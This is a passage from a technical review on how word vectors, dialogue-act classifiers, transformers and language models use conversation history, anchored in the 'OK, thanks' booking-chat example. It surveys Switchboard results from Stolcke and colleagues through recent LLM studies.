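This is a version of a famous result about early neural networks. A perceptron, the classic artificial neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The lecture notes *The XOR Problem* give the corresponding proof that a single perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It can compute all 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs except this one and its opposite, "both the same". Acceptance in the table is a case of "both the same", because a reply accepts a claim when both are positive or both are negative.

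The notes solve the problem with an intermediate layer of neurons, and the same method works for the replies. One intermediate neuron fires only when "Yes it is" follows a positive claim, and another only when "No it isn't" follows a negative claim. The output neuron signals acceptance if either has fired. Multiplication is a more compact solution. If positive claims and replies count as +1 and negative ones as −1, their product is +1 for every acceptance and −1 for every rejection. In both solutions, words and history interact, meaning that the effect of the reply depends on the claim before it.

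Hessel and Lee found the same contrast in artificial data whose labels depended on the product of two inputs. A linear model was 52.8% accurate, against 50% for guessing, while a small neural network reached 99.0%. When they removed the interaction between the inputs from the network's predictions, its accuracy fell to 53.8%. Their method runs a trained model on every text paired with every image and averages the outputs to find what each text and each image contributes by itself. The same operation reduced a different model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on a set of questions about pictures, which its designers had balanced so that neither the question nor the picture alone would be enough to give the answer.

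However, Hessel and Lee also tested seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the sentiment of posts with pictures. Removing the interaction often reduced performance little or not at all, even where the more flexible model had beaten the linear one. The same could easily happen with dialogue. A satisfaction model might improve when given the history because it has learned that failed chats tend to leave people dissatisfied, whatever they write at the end. The improvement would be real, but it would not show that the model had used the failure to interpret "OK, thanks". Researchers could test for this with Hessel and Lee's method by pairing each final message with the histories of other chats.

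### What should a word vector be expected to represent?

Bernardi and colleagues argue that these gaps make distributional semantics incomplete as a theory of meaning. They say its vectors capture only generic knowledge and so miss cases like the "red box" with red things in it. They also find methods that adjust a word's vector to its context insufficient, because those available in 2015 typically used only one neighbouring word or one sentence as context.

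One proposal is to borrow an idea from dynamic semantics, which treats the meaning of an expression as its potential to change the context. The context includes what the speakers have established so far, and each utterance changes it from one state to another. In a booking chat, "OK, thanks" might change "the assistant has made a booking" to "the user has accepted the booking", or "the request is still open" to "the user has dropped the request". A model would therefore need to represent the state before the message to work out the state after it.

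Small grammatical words matter a great deal on this view. After "A few students attended the lecture", people tend to say what those students did there, such as take notes. After "Few of the students attended the lecture", they tend to talk about the students who stayed away. The word "they" in the next sentence is therefore likely to refer to different people in each case.

Westera and Boleda (2019) distinguish expression meaning from speaker meaning. Their distinction offers a reply that such critics expect the wrong thing of word vectors. They apply it to entailment (what follows logically from what) as well as to reference and truth. Boleda also co-authored the 2015 paper, which the 2019 paper does not discuss. The 2019 paper's slogan is "words don't refer, speakers do". The vector for "cat" summarises occurrences of the word, not encounters with the animal. Being a cat entails being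 an animal, but being the word "cat" does not entail being the word "animal", so it is a mistake to look for this entailment in the vectors.

Westera and Boleda say that the many uses of an expression may have nothing in common except the expression itself, whereas a speaker on one occasion can mean something quite definite. They illustrate this difference with a neural network that finds an object in a picture from somebody's description. The network starts with word vectors, then combines them with a representation of the picture to identify which object the speaker means.

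The 60% limit on sorting the 100 identical messages holds whether or not it reflects a fault in the vectors. Westera and Boleda have the better case in arguing that it does not. A vector for "OK, thanks" that included resignation as a fixed part of its meaning would be wrong for 60 of the 100 users. Fluent English speakers who saw only the messages would sort them no better.

But assigning the problem to speaker meaning does not solve it. A dialogue system would need a representation of the conversation in place of the picture, which is essentially what Bernardi and colleagues ask for.

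The reply also does not deal with all of their examples. The difference between "few" and "a few" recurs across speakers and occasions, so by Westera and Boleda's own definition it belongs to expression meaning, and a good vector should reflect it. Boleda reports that older distributional models could not account for function words such as "the" and "some", and that researchers typically removed these words from the vocabulary. Doing this to "Yes it is" would leave almost nothing. She adds that more recent neural models do provide usable representations of function words.

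"Yes it is" also suggests that the two positions are closer than they seem. The phrase can keep one constant meaning, roughly "the positive version of what you said is true", while speakers use it to accept one claim and reject another. This fits Westera and Boleda's idea of a fixed starting point for interpretation. It also fits the idea of a potential to change the context, because the same rule can produce different results in different contexts. Neither paper establishes whether a list of numbers derived from neighbouring words can encode such a rule.

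Emerson takes a position between the two. He distinguishes an expression's standing meaning, which abstracts over its uses, from its occasion meaning, which is what it means in a particular use. He considers explaining how context produces the occasion meaning to be one goal of semantics. He suggests that in models like BERT, the vectors that enter the network can be seen as standing meanings and those that leave it as occasion meanings. On this account, the dispute is partly about how much the word "semantics" should cover.

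The dispute has more practical consequences in engineering. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that designers of text embeddings should make implied meaning a central aim. Embeddings often determine which texts a larger system retrieves or passes on, so if they drop a signal of the writer's intent, later stages may never receive it. They acknowledge the opposing view that embeddings should stay general and take little compute, while language models do the contextual reasoning. That view is close to Westera and Boleda's division of labour.

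Sun and colleagues tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets that required some grasp of implied meaning, and compared them with a baseline that only recorded which word pieces a text contained. They call the improvement over the baseline marginal. That is fair for some of the smaller models, one of which averaged 64.8% against the baseline's 62.2%, but it understates the gain from the best embeddings built from large language models, which averaged about 75%. On implicature, the best model scored 80.3% and the baseline 56.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that embeddings do better when the implied meaning has regular cues in the wording.

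Better training may well help embeddings pick up such cues. But it can't help them distinguish the bare "OK, thanks" at the end of one booking chat from the same message at the end of the other, because both contain exactly the same cues. To reflect the difference, the vector has to encode some of the rest of the conversation too.

Bernardi and colleagues proposed several tests for models that take in the discourse. One is whether the phrase "red box" leads a model to a different picture after it has processed the story about sorting objects by colour. Another is whether it can pick the most coherent next utterance. In the booking chats, a model might choose between "Enjoy your meal!" and "I'm sorry I couldn't find you a table". A words-only model would rank these replies the same way in both chats. But if the options included "You're welcome", the test would reveal little, because that is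 a natural reply to thanks in both chats.

They were less keen on dialogue-act labelling as a test, because the studies they cite looked at utterances in isolation and because they considered the lists of labels largely arbitrary. Researchers can address the first objection by giving the model earlier turns. The second is harder to answer when a list is as coarse as that of the HIS restaurant system, whose "bye" label would fit both "OK, thanks" messages.

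## Recognising dialogue acts from word vectors, with and without history

Researchers were giving models the earlier turns of a dialogue long before Bernardi and colleagues criticised tests on isolated utterances. This work mainly used Switchboard, the telephone calls in which Jurafsky and colleagues counted the uses of "yeah". Most of it dates from 2000 to 2020, before large language models, so its scores are out of date. The comparisons are still useful because several studies tested similar models with and without the surrounding turns.

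### The Switchboard task

Stolcke, Ries and colleagues set out the standard version of the task in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000). The data are phone calls in which two strangers chat about a general topic. Labellers had used about 220 combinations of tags, which the researchers merged into 42 acts to improve agreement between labellers and give each act enough examples. Models are trained on 1,115 labelled calls and tested on about 4,000 utterances from 19 others.

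Some dialogue acts are much more common than others. Statements make up 36% of all utterances, backchannels 19% and opinions 13%, while the whole collection contains only 338 rejections and 67 thanks. A model that labelled every utterance as a statement would be right 35% of the time on the test calls. Human labellers agreed on 84% of utterances, a figure researchers often treat as the highest score a model could reach.

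Some labels depend on what came before. In a sample call, one speaker says "yeah" three times. Two answer questions, such as "So do you go to college right now?", but the last follows "Oh, good for you" and is labelled a backchannel.

### Multiplying words by sequence

The model that Stolcke and colleagues built has two parts. One estimates how likely the words would be if the speaker were performing a given act. It does this with a separate language model for each act, which predicts each word from the two before it. The other part, which they call a discourse grammar, estimates how likely each act is after the acts before it. The model multiplies the two estimates:

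score of an act = P(words | act) × P(act | previous acts)

This is Bayes' rule without its denominator, which is the same for every act and so doesn't affect which one wins.

The calculation for "yeah" shows how this works. In the labelled calls, "yeah" makes up 34% of backchannels, a backchannel follows 26% of statements, and a "yes" answer follows 30% of yes-no questions. Suppose also that half of all "yes" answers are just "yeah", and that it is rare (1%) for a backchannel to follow a question or for a "yes" answer to follow a statement. The scores are then:

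| Previous act | "Yes" answer | Backchannel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no question | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.150 | 0.34 × 0.01 = 0.003 |
| Statement | 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.34 × 0.26 = 0.088 |

The word alone slightly favours an answer, but after a statement the sequence outweighs it. (In logarithms, the product becomes a words score plus a history score, so this model is additive and could not handle both uses of "Yes it is".)

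The model is not given the true labels of the neighbouring utterances, so it compares all possible sequences of acts for the whole call, using later utterances as well as earlier ones. A "yes" can therefore reveal that the utterance before it was a question, but an assistant that has to reply straight away could not use this evidence. Stolcke and colleagues point out that the method can also run on the earlier utterances alone, but their results are for whole calls.

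| Information about acts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, only the words | 54.3% |
| How common each act is | 68.2% |
| Sequences of two acts | 70.6% |
| Sequences of three acts | 71.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing that some acts are much more common than others, which involves no context. *Investigating the Portability of Corpus-Derived Cue Phrases for Dialogue Act Classification* (Webb and Liu, 2008) credits the sequence model with about 20 percentage points. The actual total is 16.7 points, of which only 2.8 come from the order of the acts.

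However, the order of acts is more informative than 2.8 points would suggest. Stolcke and colleagues also measured how well the discourse grammar predicted the next act without using its words. Given only the frequencies of the acts and the identity of the speakers, the uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 9.0 equally likely acts. Adding the previous act reduced this to 5.1. Much of this information is redundant once the words are known, because the wording of a question usually shows that it is one. For example, 88% of the utterances that begin with "do you" are yes-no questions.

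### How far the words go

In 2005, Webb, Hepple and Wilks showed that a much simpler method could do about as well without any context. As Webb and Liu explain, the method collects every sequence of one to four words in the training calls and calculates how often each one occurs with each act. It keeps the sequences that are frequent and predictive enough as cue phrases. It then labels a new utterance with the act that goes with the most predictive cue phrase in that utterance. "Can you" points to a yes-no question, "where is" to a question that asks for information, and "right" or "ok" to agreement.

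Milajevs and Purver give the accuracy of this method as 71.9%, slightly above the 71.0% of Stolcke and colleagues. The 71.9% is probably from the best single run. Webb and Liu report an average of 69.09% over different divisions of the data, with a high of 71.29%, and Webb and Ferguson (2010), in *Automatic Extraction of Cue Phrases for Cross-Corpus Dialogue Act Classification*, give 69% and 72%. The average is close to the 68.2% that Stolcke and colleagues got from words and frequencies. Whether judged by its average or its best run, a words-only model came within about two points of one that used the whole call.

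Webb and his co-authors also tried adding a model of act sequences to the cue phrases and found no significant improvement. Webb and Liu suggest that much of dialogue processing may therefore happen "at a very shallow level". Webb and Ferguson's results also support this. They looked for cue phrases that predicted the same act in both Switchboard and a collection of recorded meetings, and with just 148 of these they labelled 72% of Switchboard utterances correctly. However, they had made the task easier by merging statements and opinions, so always choosing the most common label would score 51%.

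These results are good evidence that wording identifies most acts in casual phone calls, but weaker evidence about dialogue processing in general. A rule that "ok" means agreement can be right most of the time and still fail on every "ok" that does something else. If a system's task depends on interpreting "ok" correctly, success with "where is" does not make up for these errors.

### Adding up word vectors

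A model that relies on cue phrases treats every word as a separate item, so it can't apply what it learns about "yeah" to "yep". Word vectors should help, because the two words have similar vectors. Milajevs and Purver tested this by labelling each utterance according to the five most similar utterances in the training calls. Accuracy was 60.2% when they represented an utterance by counts of its words, 62.1% with counts of neighbouring word pairs, and 63.9% with the sum of its word vectors, which were built from Google's digitised books.

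The vectors thus did better than plain counts but much worse than the cue phrases. One error suggests why the cue phrases did better. A speaker began a question with "Well what do you think" and went on to ask about making children do a year of public service. Adding the vectors led the system to label this a yes-no question. The word "what" should have prevented the error, but it was only one of 20 words in the sum. A cue-phrase method can classify the question from "what do you" alone.

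Milajevs and Purver also wanted to correct errors like the two opening "Okay"s, which their system had mislabelled because it ignored the other turns. They joined the previous utterance's vector to the current one's, but accuracy fell to 56.9%. They attributed the drop to their method of compression. They reduced every vector to 50 numbers before comparing utterances, and joining two vectors had doubled the amount that these 50 numbers had to represent. The method of comparison probably lowered accuracy further, since two utterances now counted as similar only if the utterances before them were similar too. For example, a "yeah" after a question about childcare might be far from a "yeah" after a question about baseball.

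They concluded that the fault was in how they had added the history, since other researchers had found history useful. This is reasonable, but their experiment does show that adding context can make a model worse.

In *On the Effects of Using word2vec Representations in Neural Networks*, Cerisara, Král and Lenc (2020) raised a different doubt, about the word vectors themselves. They used word2vec, a popular method for learning static embeddings, trained on Google News. A simple linear classifier scored 67.4% when given a list of the words in each utterance, 61.5% when given the average of their word2vec vectors, and 69.1% when given both.

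They then built a recurrent neural network, which reads an utterance word by word and updates a vector as it goes. The network also received a list of the words in the previous sentence. It adjusted its word vectors during training, so they could compare different starting points. It reached 72.5% when it started from word2vec and 72.8% when it started from random numbers. The difference is well within the margin of error of 1.35 points, so word2vec apparently didn't help. The pattern was the same for a collection of French dialogues, at 92.7% and 92.8%.

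Word2vec did not help even when Cerisara and colleagues used less training data, so the size of the training set does not seem to explain the result. The vectors did matter to the network, because accuracy fell to 69.7% when the researchers kept the random vectors fixed. They think word2vec probably did not help because it captures the wrong kind of similarity. "Yes" and "not" have a cosine of 0.39 in word2vec, but about 0 in the vectors that the network learned. Word2vec also places "what" near "something" and "everything", while the network placed it near "how" and "who".

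A weakness of the distributional hypothesis for recognising dialogue acts is that words used in similar contexts can perform opposite acts. "Yes" and "no", for example, both answer the same questions. Word vectors helped Milajevs and Purver because their method could not learn from the labels which words mattered. A network trained on nearly 200,000 labelled utterances can learn this directly, so it benefits less from similarities taken from books or news.

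### Three ways to supply the history

*The Influence of Context on Dialog Act Recognition* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2015) gives the most detailed comparison of ways to supply the history. Its linear classifier received between zero and five earlier utterances and nothing from later in the call. The history was supplied in three forms: the act that human labellers had assigned to each earlier utterance, the words of those utterances marked to show how far back each one came from, and the same words unmarked and mixed in with those of the current utterance. The table gives the accuracies for a version of the task with 44 labels.

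| Earlier utterances | Human labels | Marked words | Unmarked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.57% | 70.57% | 70.57% |
| 1 | 75.56% | 72.97% | 57.52% |
| 2 | 76.29% | 75.12% | 51.09% |
| 3 | 76.42% | 74.76% | 44.48% |
| 5 | 76.36% | 74.41% | 38.24% |

With five earlier utterances mixed in, the classifier was barely better than one that always chose the most common label, because the mixture did not record who had said what, or when. If one person asks "Do you have any pets?" and the other says "Yeah", the mixture for the reply contains "do you", one of the best signs of a question. The earlier utterances are also often longer than the current one and so outweigh it. From one utterance to the next, five of the six utterances in the mixture stay the same, even though the correct label may change completely.

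Marking the words solves this problem, because "do you" in the current utterance and "do you" one utterance back become separate features. The classifier can learn that the first suggests a question and the second an answer. But every word now has several versions, each with fewer examples to learn from. The labels probably helped more because a single label, such as "yes-no question", covers thousands of differently worded questions.

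Nearly all the benefit came from the nearest utterance. Its label added 5.0 points, the second nearest added 0.7 and the third 0.1, and Ribeiro and colleagues found no statistically significant gain beyond the second. Stolcke and colleagues had also gained little from longer sequences. They connected this with adjacency pairs, such as a question and its answer, but acknowledged that a lack of training data could be the cause.

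Older turns can still matter to what people do with words. Labels such as "answer" and "agreement" describe how an utterance relates to the one just before it, so the previous utterance is the best guide to them. Strangers chatting on the phone also have no task that stays open for ten turns. In a booking chat, the last message may be enough to identify an acknowledgement, but recognising that the user has given up may require everything since the first request.

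The choice of labels also affects how useful the history appears. The 44-label version has a label for the continuation of an utterance that the other speaker interrupted. Such an utterance often begins two places back, before the interruption, which may be why marked words from the second utterance back were so useful. When Ribeiro and colleagues rejoined the interrupted utterances, leaving 42 labels, accuracy without context was 73.69%. Marked words then added only 1.2 points, all from the nearest utterance, but human labels still added 5.4.

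### When the labels are guesses

A working system has no human to label each turn as it arrives. To see how much this matters, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier without context on half of the Switchboard data and used it to label the other half. About 70% of its labels were right in the 44-label version. They then ran new tests on the second half, using these predicted labels as the history.

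| Tests on half the data | 44 labels | 42 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Three human labels | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Three predicted labels | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| Marked words, best result | 73.9% | 74.0% |

Replacing the human labels with predictions removed about half of the benefit. Using the earlier words directly then worked better than using the predicted acts in the 44-label version, but the predicted acts still worked better with 42 labels. The 76.42% is therefore an upper limit for this method, which a live system would not reach. The human labels also give the classifier indirect access to people's understanding of the conversation, because the labellers had read the transcript.

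A booking assistant would have an advantage over a system listening to two strangers, because it has a record of what it said and why. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested their classifier on calls to an automated bus information line in Pittsburgh. For the callers' utterances, accuracy rose from 77.25% without history to 88.87% when the classifier was given the marked words of the system's last prompt. The prompts came from fixed templates, so their wording showed exactly what the system had asked. If a caller says only "Oakland", the function of that utterance depends on whether the system has just asked where the caller is leaving from or whether "Leaving from Oakland" is correct.

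### A network that reads one utterance after another

Later researchers let a neural network learn how to combine the utterances. Bothe, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *A Context-based Approach for Dialogue Act Recognition using Simple Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that most types of dialogue act are sensitive to context, and noted that very few earlier models had taken it into account. A related paper, *Discourse-Wizard* by Bothe, Magg and colleagues (2018), compares two models. The first uses a recurrent network to turn the words of an utterance into a vector, and predicts the act from that vector alone. The second adds another recurrent network, which reads the vectors of several utterances in order, ending with the current one.

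The words-only network was 71.76% accurate. Adding one earlier utterance raised this to 73.78%, and adding two raised it to 74.37%, after which accuracy levelled off. Like Milajevs and Purver, Bothe and colleagues represented each utterance as a vector, but this time the previous utterances helped. Bothe and colleagues' network learned from the labelled calls what to keep from each utterance and how to combine the utterances.

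In one example conversation, "Yeah." occurs twice. The words-only network labelled both as backchannels with the same confidence, 0.69, because any network that uses only the words must give identical utterances the same result. The network with context labelled the "Yeah." after "You never think about that do you?" as an answer, and the one after a statement of opinion as a backchannel. It also labelled the question correctly, whereas the words-only network labelled it an opinion.

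### What average accuracy hides

Apart from the experiments with human labels, context improves results on Switchboard by zero to about five points. As in the invented set of 1,000 messages, the average understates how much context matters for the difficult cases, because long statements that need no context greatly outnumber the short phrases that do.

Jurafsky and colleagues counted 16,634 bare uses of "yeah", about 10% of which were answers to yes-no questions. A words-only model that labels every "yeah" as a backchannel would get all of these roughly 1,660 answers wrong. If reading the previous turn corrected every one, accuracy on these answers would rise from 0% to 100%, but accuracy on the whole collection would rise by only 0.8 points.

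Distinctions that have little to do with context can also have a large effect on the average score. Ribeiro and colleagues raised their best result from 79.6% to 86.5% by merging statements and opinions into one label, a bigger gain than they got from any form of history on Switchboard. According to Webb and Ferguson, the human labellers had often marked opinions as plain statements.

Testing the difficult cases separately shows more clearly how much a source of information helps. When Stolcke and colleagues added prosody to automatically recognised words, accuracy on the full task rose only from 64.3% to 65.0%. On a test with equal numbers of agreements and backchannels, it rose from 78.2% to 81.7%, and a larger test with human transcripts confirmed that prosody helped. A similar test for history would measure how many of the bare uses of "yeah" or "okay" a model gets right with and without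 the earlier turns.

Average accuracy on Switchboard is an even poorer guide to how a model would handle "OK, thanks", because thanks and rejections together make up about 0.2% of the utterances. A model could mislabel all of them and its score would hardly change.

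## What contextual embeddings and language models add

Most of the older Switchboard models turned each utterance into features or a vector before combining it with the history. A transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's large language models, can instead relate every word of a message directly to every word of the earlier turns, if its input includes them.

### How "thanks" picks up the earlier turns

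A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. It then updates the vectors layer by layer. The main operation in each layer is attention, which replaces a token's vector with a mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the input. Żelasko, Pappagari and Dehak (2021), in *What Helps Transformers Recognize Conversational Structure?*, explain how the network chooses the proportions. It scores the similarity between the token and every token in the input by taking the dot product of their vectors, as in the top line of the cosine formula. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

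weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose that when the network updates "thanks", the word "OK" scores 1 and "thanks" itself scores 2. Suppose also that the network may receive one word from the assistant's last turn, "booked" in the successful chat or "can't" in the failed one, and that either would score 2. The weights are then:

| Input | Word from the last turn | "OK" | "thanks" |
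|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone, either chat | none | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Booked chat | "booked": 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Failed chat | "can't": 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the input is the message alone, "thanks" gets the same new vector in both chats, so this contextual embedding still depends only on the message's words. When the input includes the history, the vectors differ. The weights happen to be the same in both chats, but 42% of the mixture comes from "booked" in one and from "can't" in the other.

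Real networks apply learned transformations to the vectors before comparing and mixing them, and they stack a dozen or more layers. By the second layer, the vector for "can't" already contains some information from "find" and "restaurant", so the vector for "thanks" can reflect the assistant's failure and not just one negative word.

Attention can also handle both uses of "Yes it is", which additive models cannot. The attention weight from "is" to a word in the previous claim depends on a product of numbers from both words. The reply's effect can therefore depend on the claim, although a network still has to learn to use this.

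Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network adds information about each token's position. The network also has no built-in record of who said what. In the failed chat, the user asks for Friday and the assistant offers Saturday, so a model that confused the speakers would get the request wrong. Żelasko and colleagues therefore inserted a special token wherever the speaker changed. *NatCS* (2023), a study of customer-support dialogues, gave its dialogue-act classifier the three previous sentences, each with a speaker label.

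The labels "User:" and "Agent:" don't help in every respect. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* (2025) reports that without them, a language model keeping track of users' requests missed more of the details, but a slightly larger share of those it did report was correct.

### Which acts need the surrounding talk

Żelasko and colleagues used Switchboard to test what transformers gain from context. They took XLNet, a model pretrained on large amounts of written text, and trained it further on labelled calls. One version received one turn at a time, and the other received a long stretch of the call, including later turns that a live assistant would not have. Both versions had to find where each act began and ended as well as label it, so their scores are not comparable with the accuracies reported for earlier models.

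The single-turn version never correctly recognised 24 of the 42 acts. With the surrounding dialogue, that number fell to four. The table gives error rates for some of the acts that improved most.

| Act | Cases in the test calls | Single turn | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answer | 73 | 100% | 18% |
| Open question | 16 | 100% | 25% |
| Repeating the other person's phrase | 21 | 100% | 33% |
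| Question with "what", "where" etc. | 56 | 91% | 30% |
| Closing remark | 84 | 66% | 11% |
| Acknowledging an answer | 28 | 89% | 36% |

The single-turn version mostly misclassified "yes" answers as backchannels, as expected, since its input did not include the question before a "yeah". Of these acts, closing remarks are the closest to "OK, thanks", and adding context removed more than four-fifths of the errors on them.

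The figures for questions are harder to explain by missing context. "Where is" identifies a question on its own, and Webb's cue phrases relied on this. A words-only model that misses 91% of such questions has failed to learn something the words contained, so the comparison probably overstates how much information the other turns supplied.

Context also seems to have caused new mistakes. The version with dialogue correctly labelled every act in 427 turns where the single-turn version had made mistakes. By the paper's figures, those mistakes affected about 570 acts, or 13% of all the acts in the test. But the overall error rate fell only from 31.9% to 30.2%, so many other acts must have gone from right to wrong. These were probably long, because the error rate weighted by the number of words rose from 34.7% to 35.9%.

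Punctuation affected the overall error rate more than context did. When Żelasko and colleagues removed punctuation and capital letters, the error rate rose from 30.2% to 37.5% with the surrounding dialogue and from 31.9% to 41.1% without it, so context made up for part of the loss. The transcribers had heard the calls, so their question marks and full stops probably preserve a little of the prosody that a transcript otherwise loses.

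### What pre-training supplies

BERT and XLNet are pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled text before they are given labelled dialogues. BERT's pre-training text consists of books and encyclopedia articles, which are very unlike telephone talk. *Large-scale text pre-training helps with dialogue act recognition* (Noble and Maraev, 2021) measures how useful this pre-training is for Switchboard. In the system it describes, BERT turned each utterance into a vector, and a small recurrent network read the vectors in order, much as in the model that Bothe and colleagues built. Fine-tuning means that BERT also changed while the system learned from the labelled calls.

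| BERT's starting point | Fine-tuned? | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No | 55.6% | 7.8 |
| Random numbers | Yes | 73.8% | 32.2 |
| Pre-trained | Yes | 76.6% | 36.8 |

An act's F1 score combines the share of times the model applies the label correctly with the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all acts, so thanking counts as much as making a statement. The version without fine-tuning had a very low macro-F1 because it chose one of the two most common acts 86% of the time, while those acts made up 51% of the correct labels.

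Noble and Maraev conclude that the pre-trained vectors lack information that matters in dialogue. The vectors may instead contain that information, but the researchers' small recurrent network couldn't extract it. Either way, a designer who uses BERT's vectors without fine-tuning and adds the dialogue history will do worse than one who trains the whole system from random initial weights.

Pre-training helped once the researchers fine-tuned BERT, whereas the word2vec vectors that Cerisara and colleagues had tried as a starting point did not help. Pre-training helped most with rare dialogue acts and apparently with rare words. In the utterances that only the pre-trained version labelled correctly, the rarest word was on average 1.9 times rarer than is typical. An advantage with rare words is not much use for "OK", "yeah" and "thanks", which are among the most common words in conversation.

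Noble and Maraev also continued pre-training on unlabelled conversations from Switchboard and from recorded meetings. This raised the fine-tuned model's macro-F1 from 36.8 to 47.8, but its accuracy by less than a point. Without fine-tuning, the extra pre-training reduced accuracy to 51.1%. In *MIDAS* (2019), which covers spoken conversations between people and a machine, replacing static embeddings and a recurrent network with BERT raised F1 from 75.5% to 79.1%. More pre-training on similar conversations then added only 0.3 points.

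### Language models that label from instructions

A large language model can label dialogue acts from written instructions, without labelled examples. He and Xu (2025), in *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. They used 80 replies from people playing tutors of Italian, with 20 each of questions, hints, corrections and confirmations. They ran the tests in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

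| Earlier turns in the prompt | GPT-3.5, average of four prompts | GPT-4, one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The scores are F1, averaged over the acts. GPT-4 benefited from both earlier turns, but GPT-3.5 did worse with two than with one, perhaps because the extra turn was a distraction. GPT-4's F1 for hints rose from 0.43 to 0.77. Hints need context because telling a student that the adjective goes after the noun is a hint if they have asked for help but a correction if they have just put it first. GPT-4's F1 for questions, which are usually recognisable from their wording, fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

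The sample is very small, so GPT-4's rise in accuracy from 69% to 80% is a difference of only nine replies. Explaining the labels also helped GPT-3.5 more than showing it the conversation. Adding a one-line definition of each act to the basic prompt raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.69.

Some labels can't be assigned without earlier turns. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), models had to tell a "claim" from a "since", a statement that supports an earlier claim by the same speaker. The same sentence could be either, so every prompt included the previous two turns.

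Longer histories can matter too. *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how well models used text and sound to match backchannels to the conversations they came from. The score is the share of cases in which a model ranked the correct match in the top tenth. After fine-tuning, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored 39.9% with one preceding turn, 46.5% with three and 49.8% with five. Fine-tuning was again important, because without it LLaMA scored only 41.4% with five turns. The other three models also did best with five turns. On Switchboard, by contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant gain from using more than two earlier utterances. Choosing a suitable backchannel is a different task from labelling one, and it may depend more on what the speakers have been talking about.

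Language models have done poorly at choosing from long lists of acts, even when they could read the conversation. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) tested models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on conversations from memory and reasoning assessments, labelled with 56 acts. They gave each model the surrounding dialogue, all the labels and the guidelines. The best model reached 48% accuracy. RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT that is much smaller than these models, reached 68% on held-out patients after training on 5,000 labelled utterances from the same collection.

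*A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (2025) gives a similar result for Switchboard. GPT-4o worked through a tree of questions to label 260 utterances with the usual 42 acts, and at best it labelled 63% correctly. Stolcke and colleagues had reached 71% in 2000, on different test utterances, with a model trained on labelled calls.

These low scores partly reflect labelling conventions that are hard for a model to infer. In the clinical conversations, 74% of the errors on "elaboration" came from choosing the general label "statement", and the human annotators agreed on only 71% of utterances. But the models also tended to label both backchannels and acceptances as acknowledgements, so a booking assistant relying on these labels could not reliably tell whether the user had agreed to a table.

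Arumugam and colleagues did not test their models without the surrounding dialogue, so their results do not show how much that context helped. In *Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?*, Qamar, Tong and Huang (2025) looked for the causes of language models' poor results on conversations with several speakers and 50 possible dialogue acts. They found that the models struggled with three tasks that come before choosing a label: following how speakers manage turns, identifying the general function of an utterance, and working out the structure of the dialogue. Giving a model the earlier dialogue does not ensure that it can do any of these.

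Researchers still differ in how much dialogue history they give the model. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a language model labels each user turn using up to eight preceding turns. Its ten labels distinguish a request to change work that basically functions from a report that the work is broken, which can be hard to do from the request alone. The prompt for bank calls in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) contains one recorded statement and no earlier turns. The recording preserves the tone of voice, but when a caller answers a question with "okay", the model does not receive the question.

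### Embeddings trained to match topics

Many systems rely on general-purpose text embeddings, which developers train once and reuse for search, grouping and classification. Sun and colleagues found in tests that the weaker embeddings barely beat a simple record of word pieces, and they attribute this to the training method. The network usually learns from pairs of texts, placing the two members of a pair close together and unrelated texts further apart.

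Sun and colleagues point out that the training pairs are mostly sentences with similar literal meanings, or search queries matched with relevant documents. A typical pair is "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick". A network trained on such pairs learns to recognise paraphrases and topics, but rarely learns to detect what a writer is implying.

The embeddings perform unevenly across individual tests. On presupposition, which concerns what a speaker takes for granted, the BERT-based model S-BERT scored 72.8%, below the word-piece baseline's 75.3%. On the political leaning of news articles, an embedding built from a language model scored 71.5%, compared with 41.6% for the baseline. A single average for "implied meaning" is therefore a poor guide to whether an embedding would help with a particular task.

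Embedding the whole conversation would give the two booking chats different vectors, but the difference might not be useful. Both users make the same request, so an embedding trained to match topics would probably place the chats close together. A company searching for more chats like the failed one might then find successful bookings at Italian restaurants.

There is some evidence that including more dialogue can make an embedding worse. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* studies a system that searches for similar examples to show to a language model. The system consistently did better when it searched with embeddings of the user's turns alone than when it included the agent's turns. The language model still received both sides of the conversation, so the history was useful for interpretation even though the agent's turns did not help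 the search.

Sun and colleagues propose training on pairs that look alike but imply different things, and the two booking chats are a good example. They also see promise in embeddings that follow an instruction. The same chat could get one vector with the instruction "find users who gave up" and a different one with "find requests for Italian food".

### The same question in different situations

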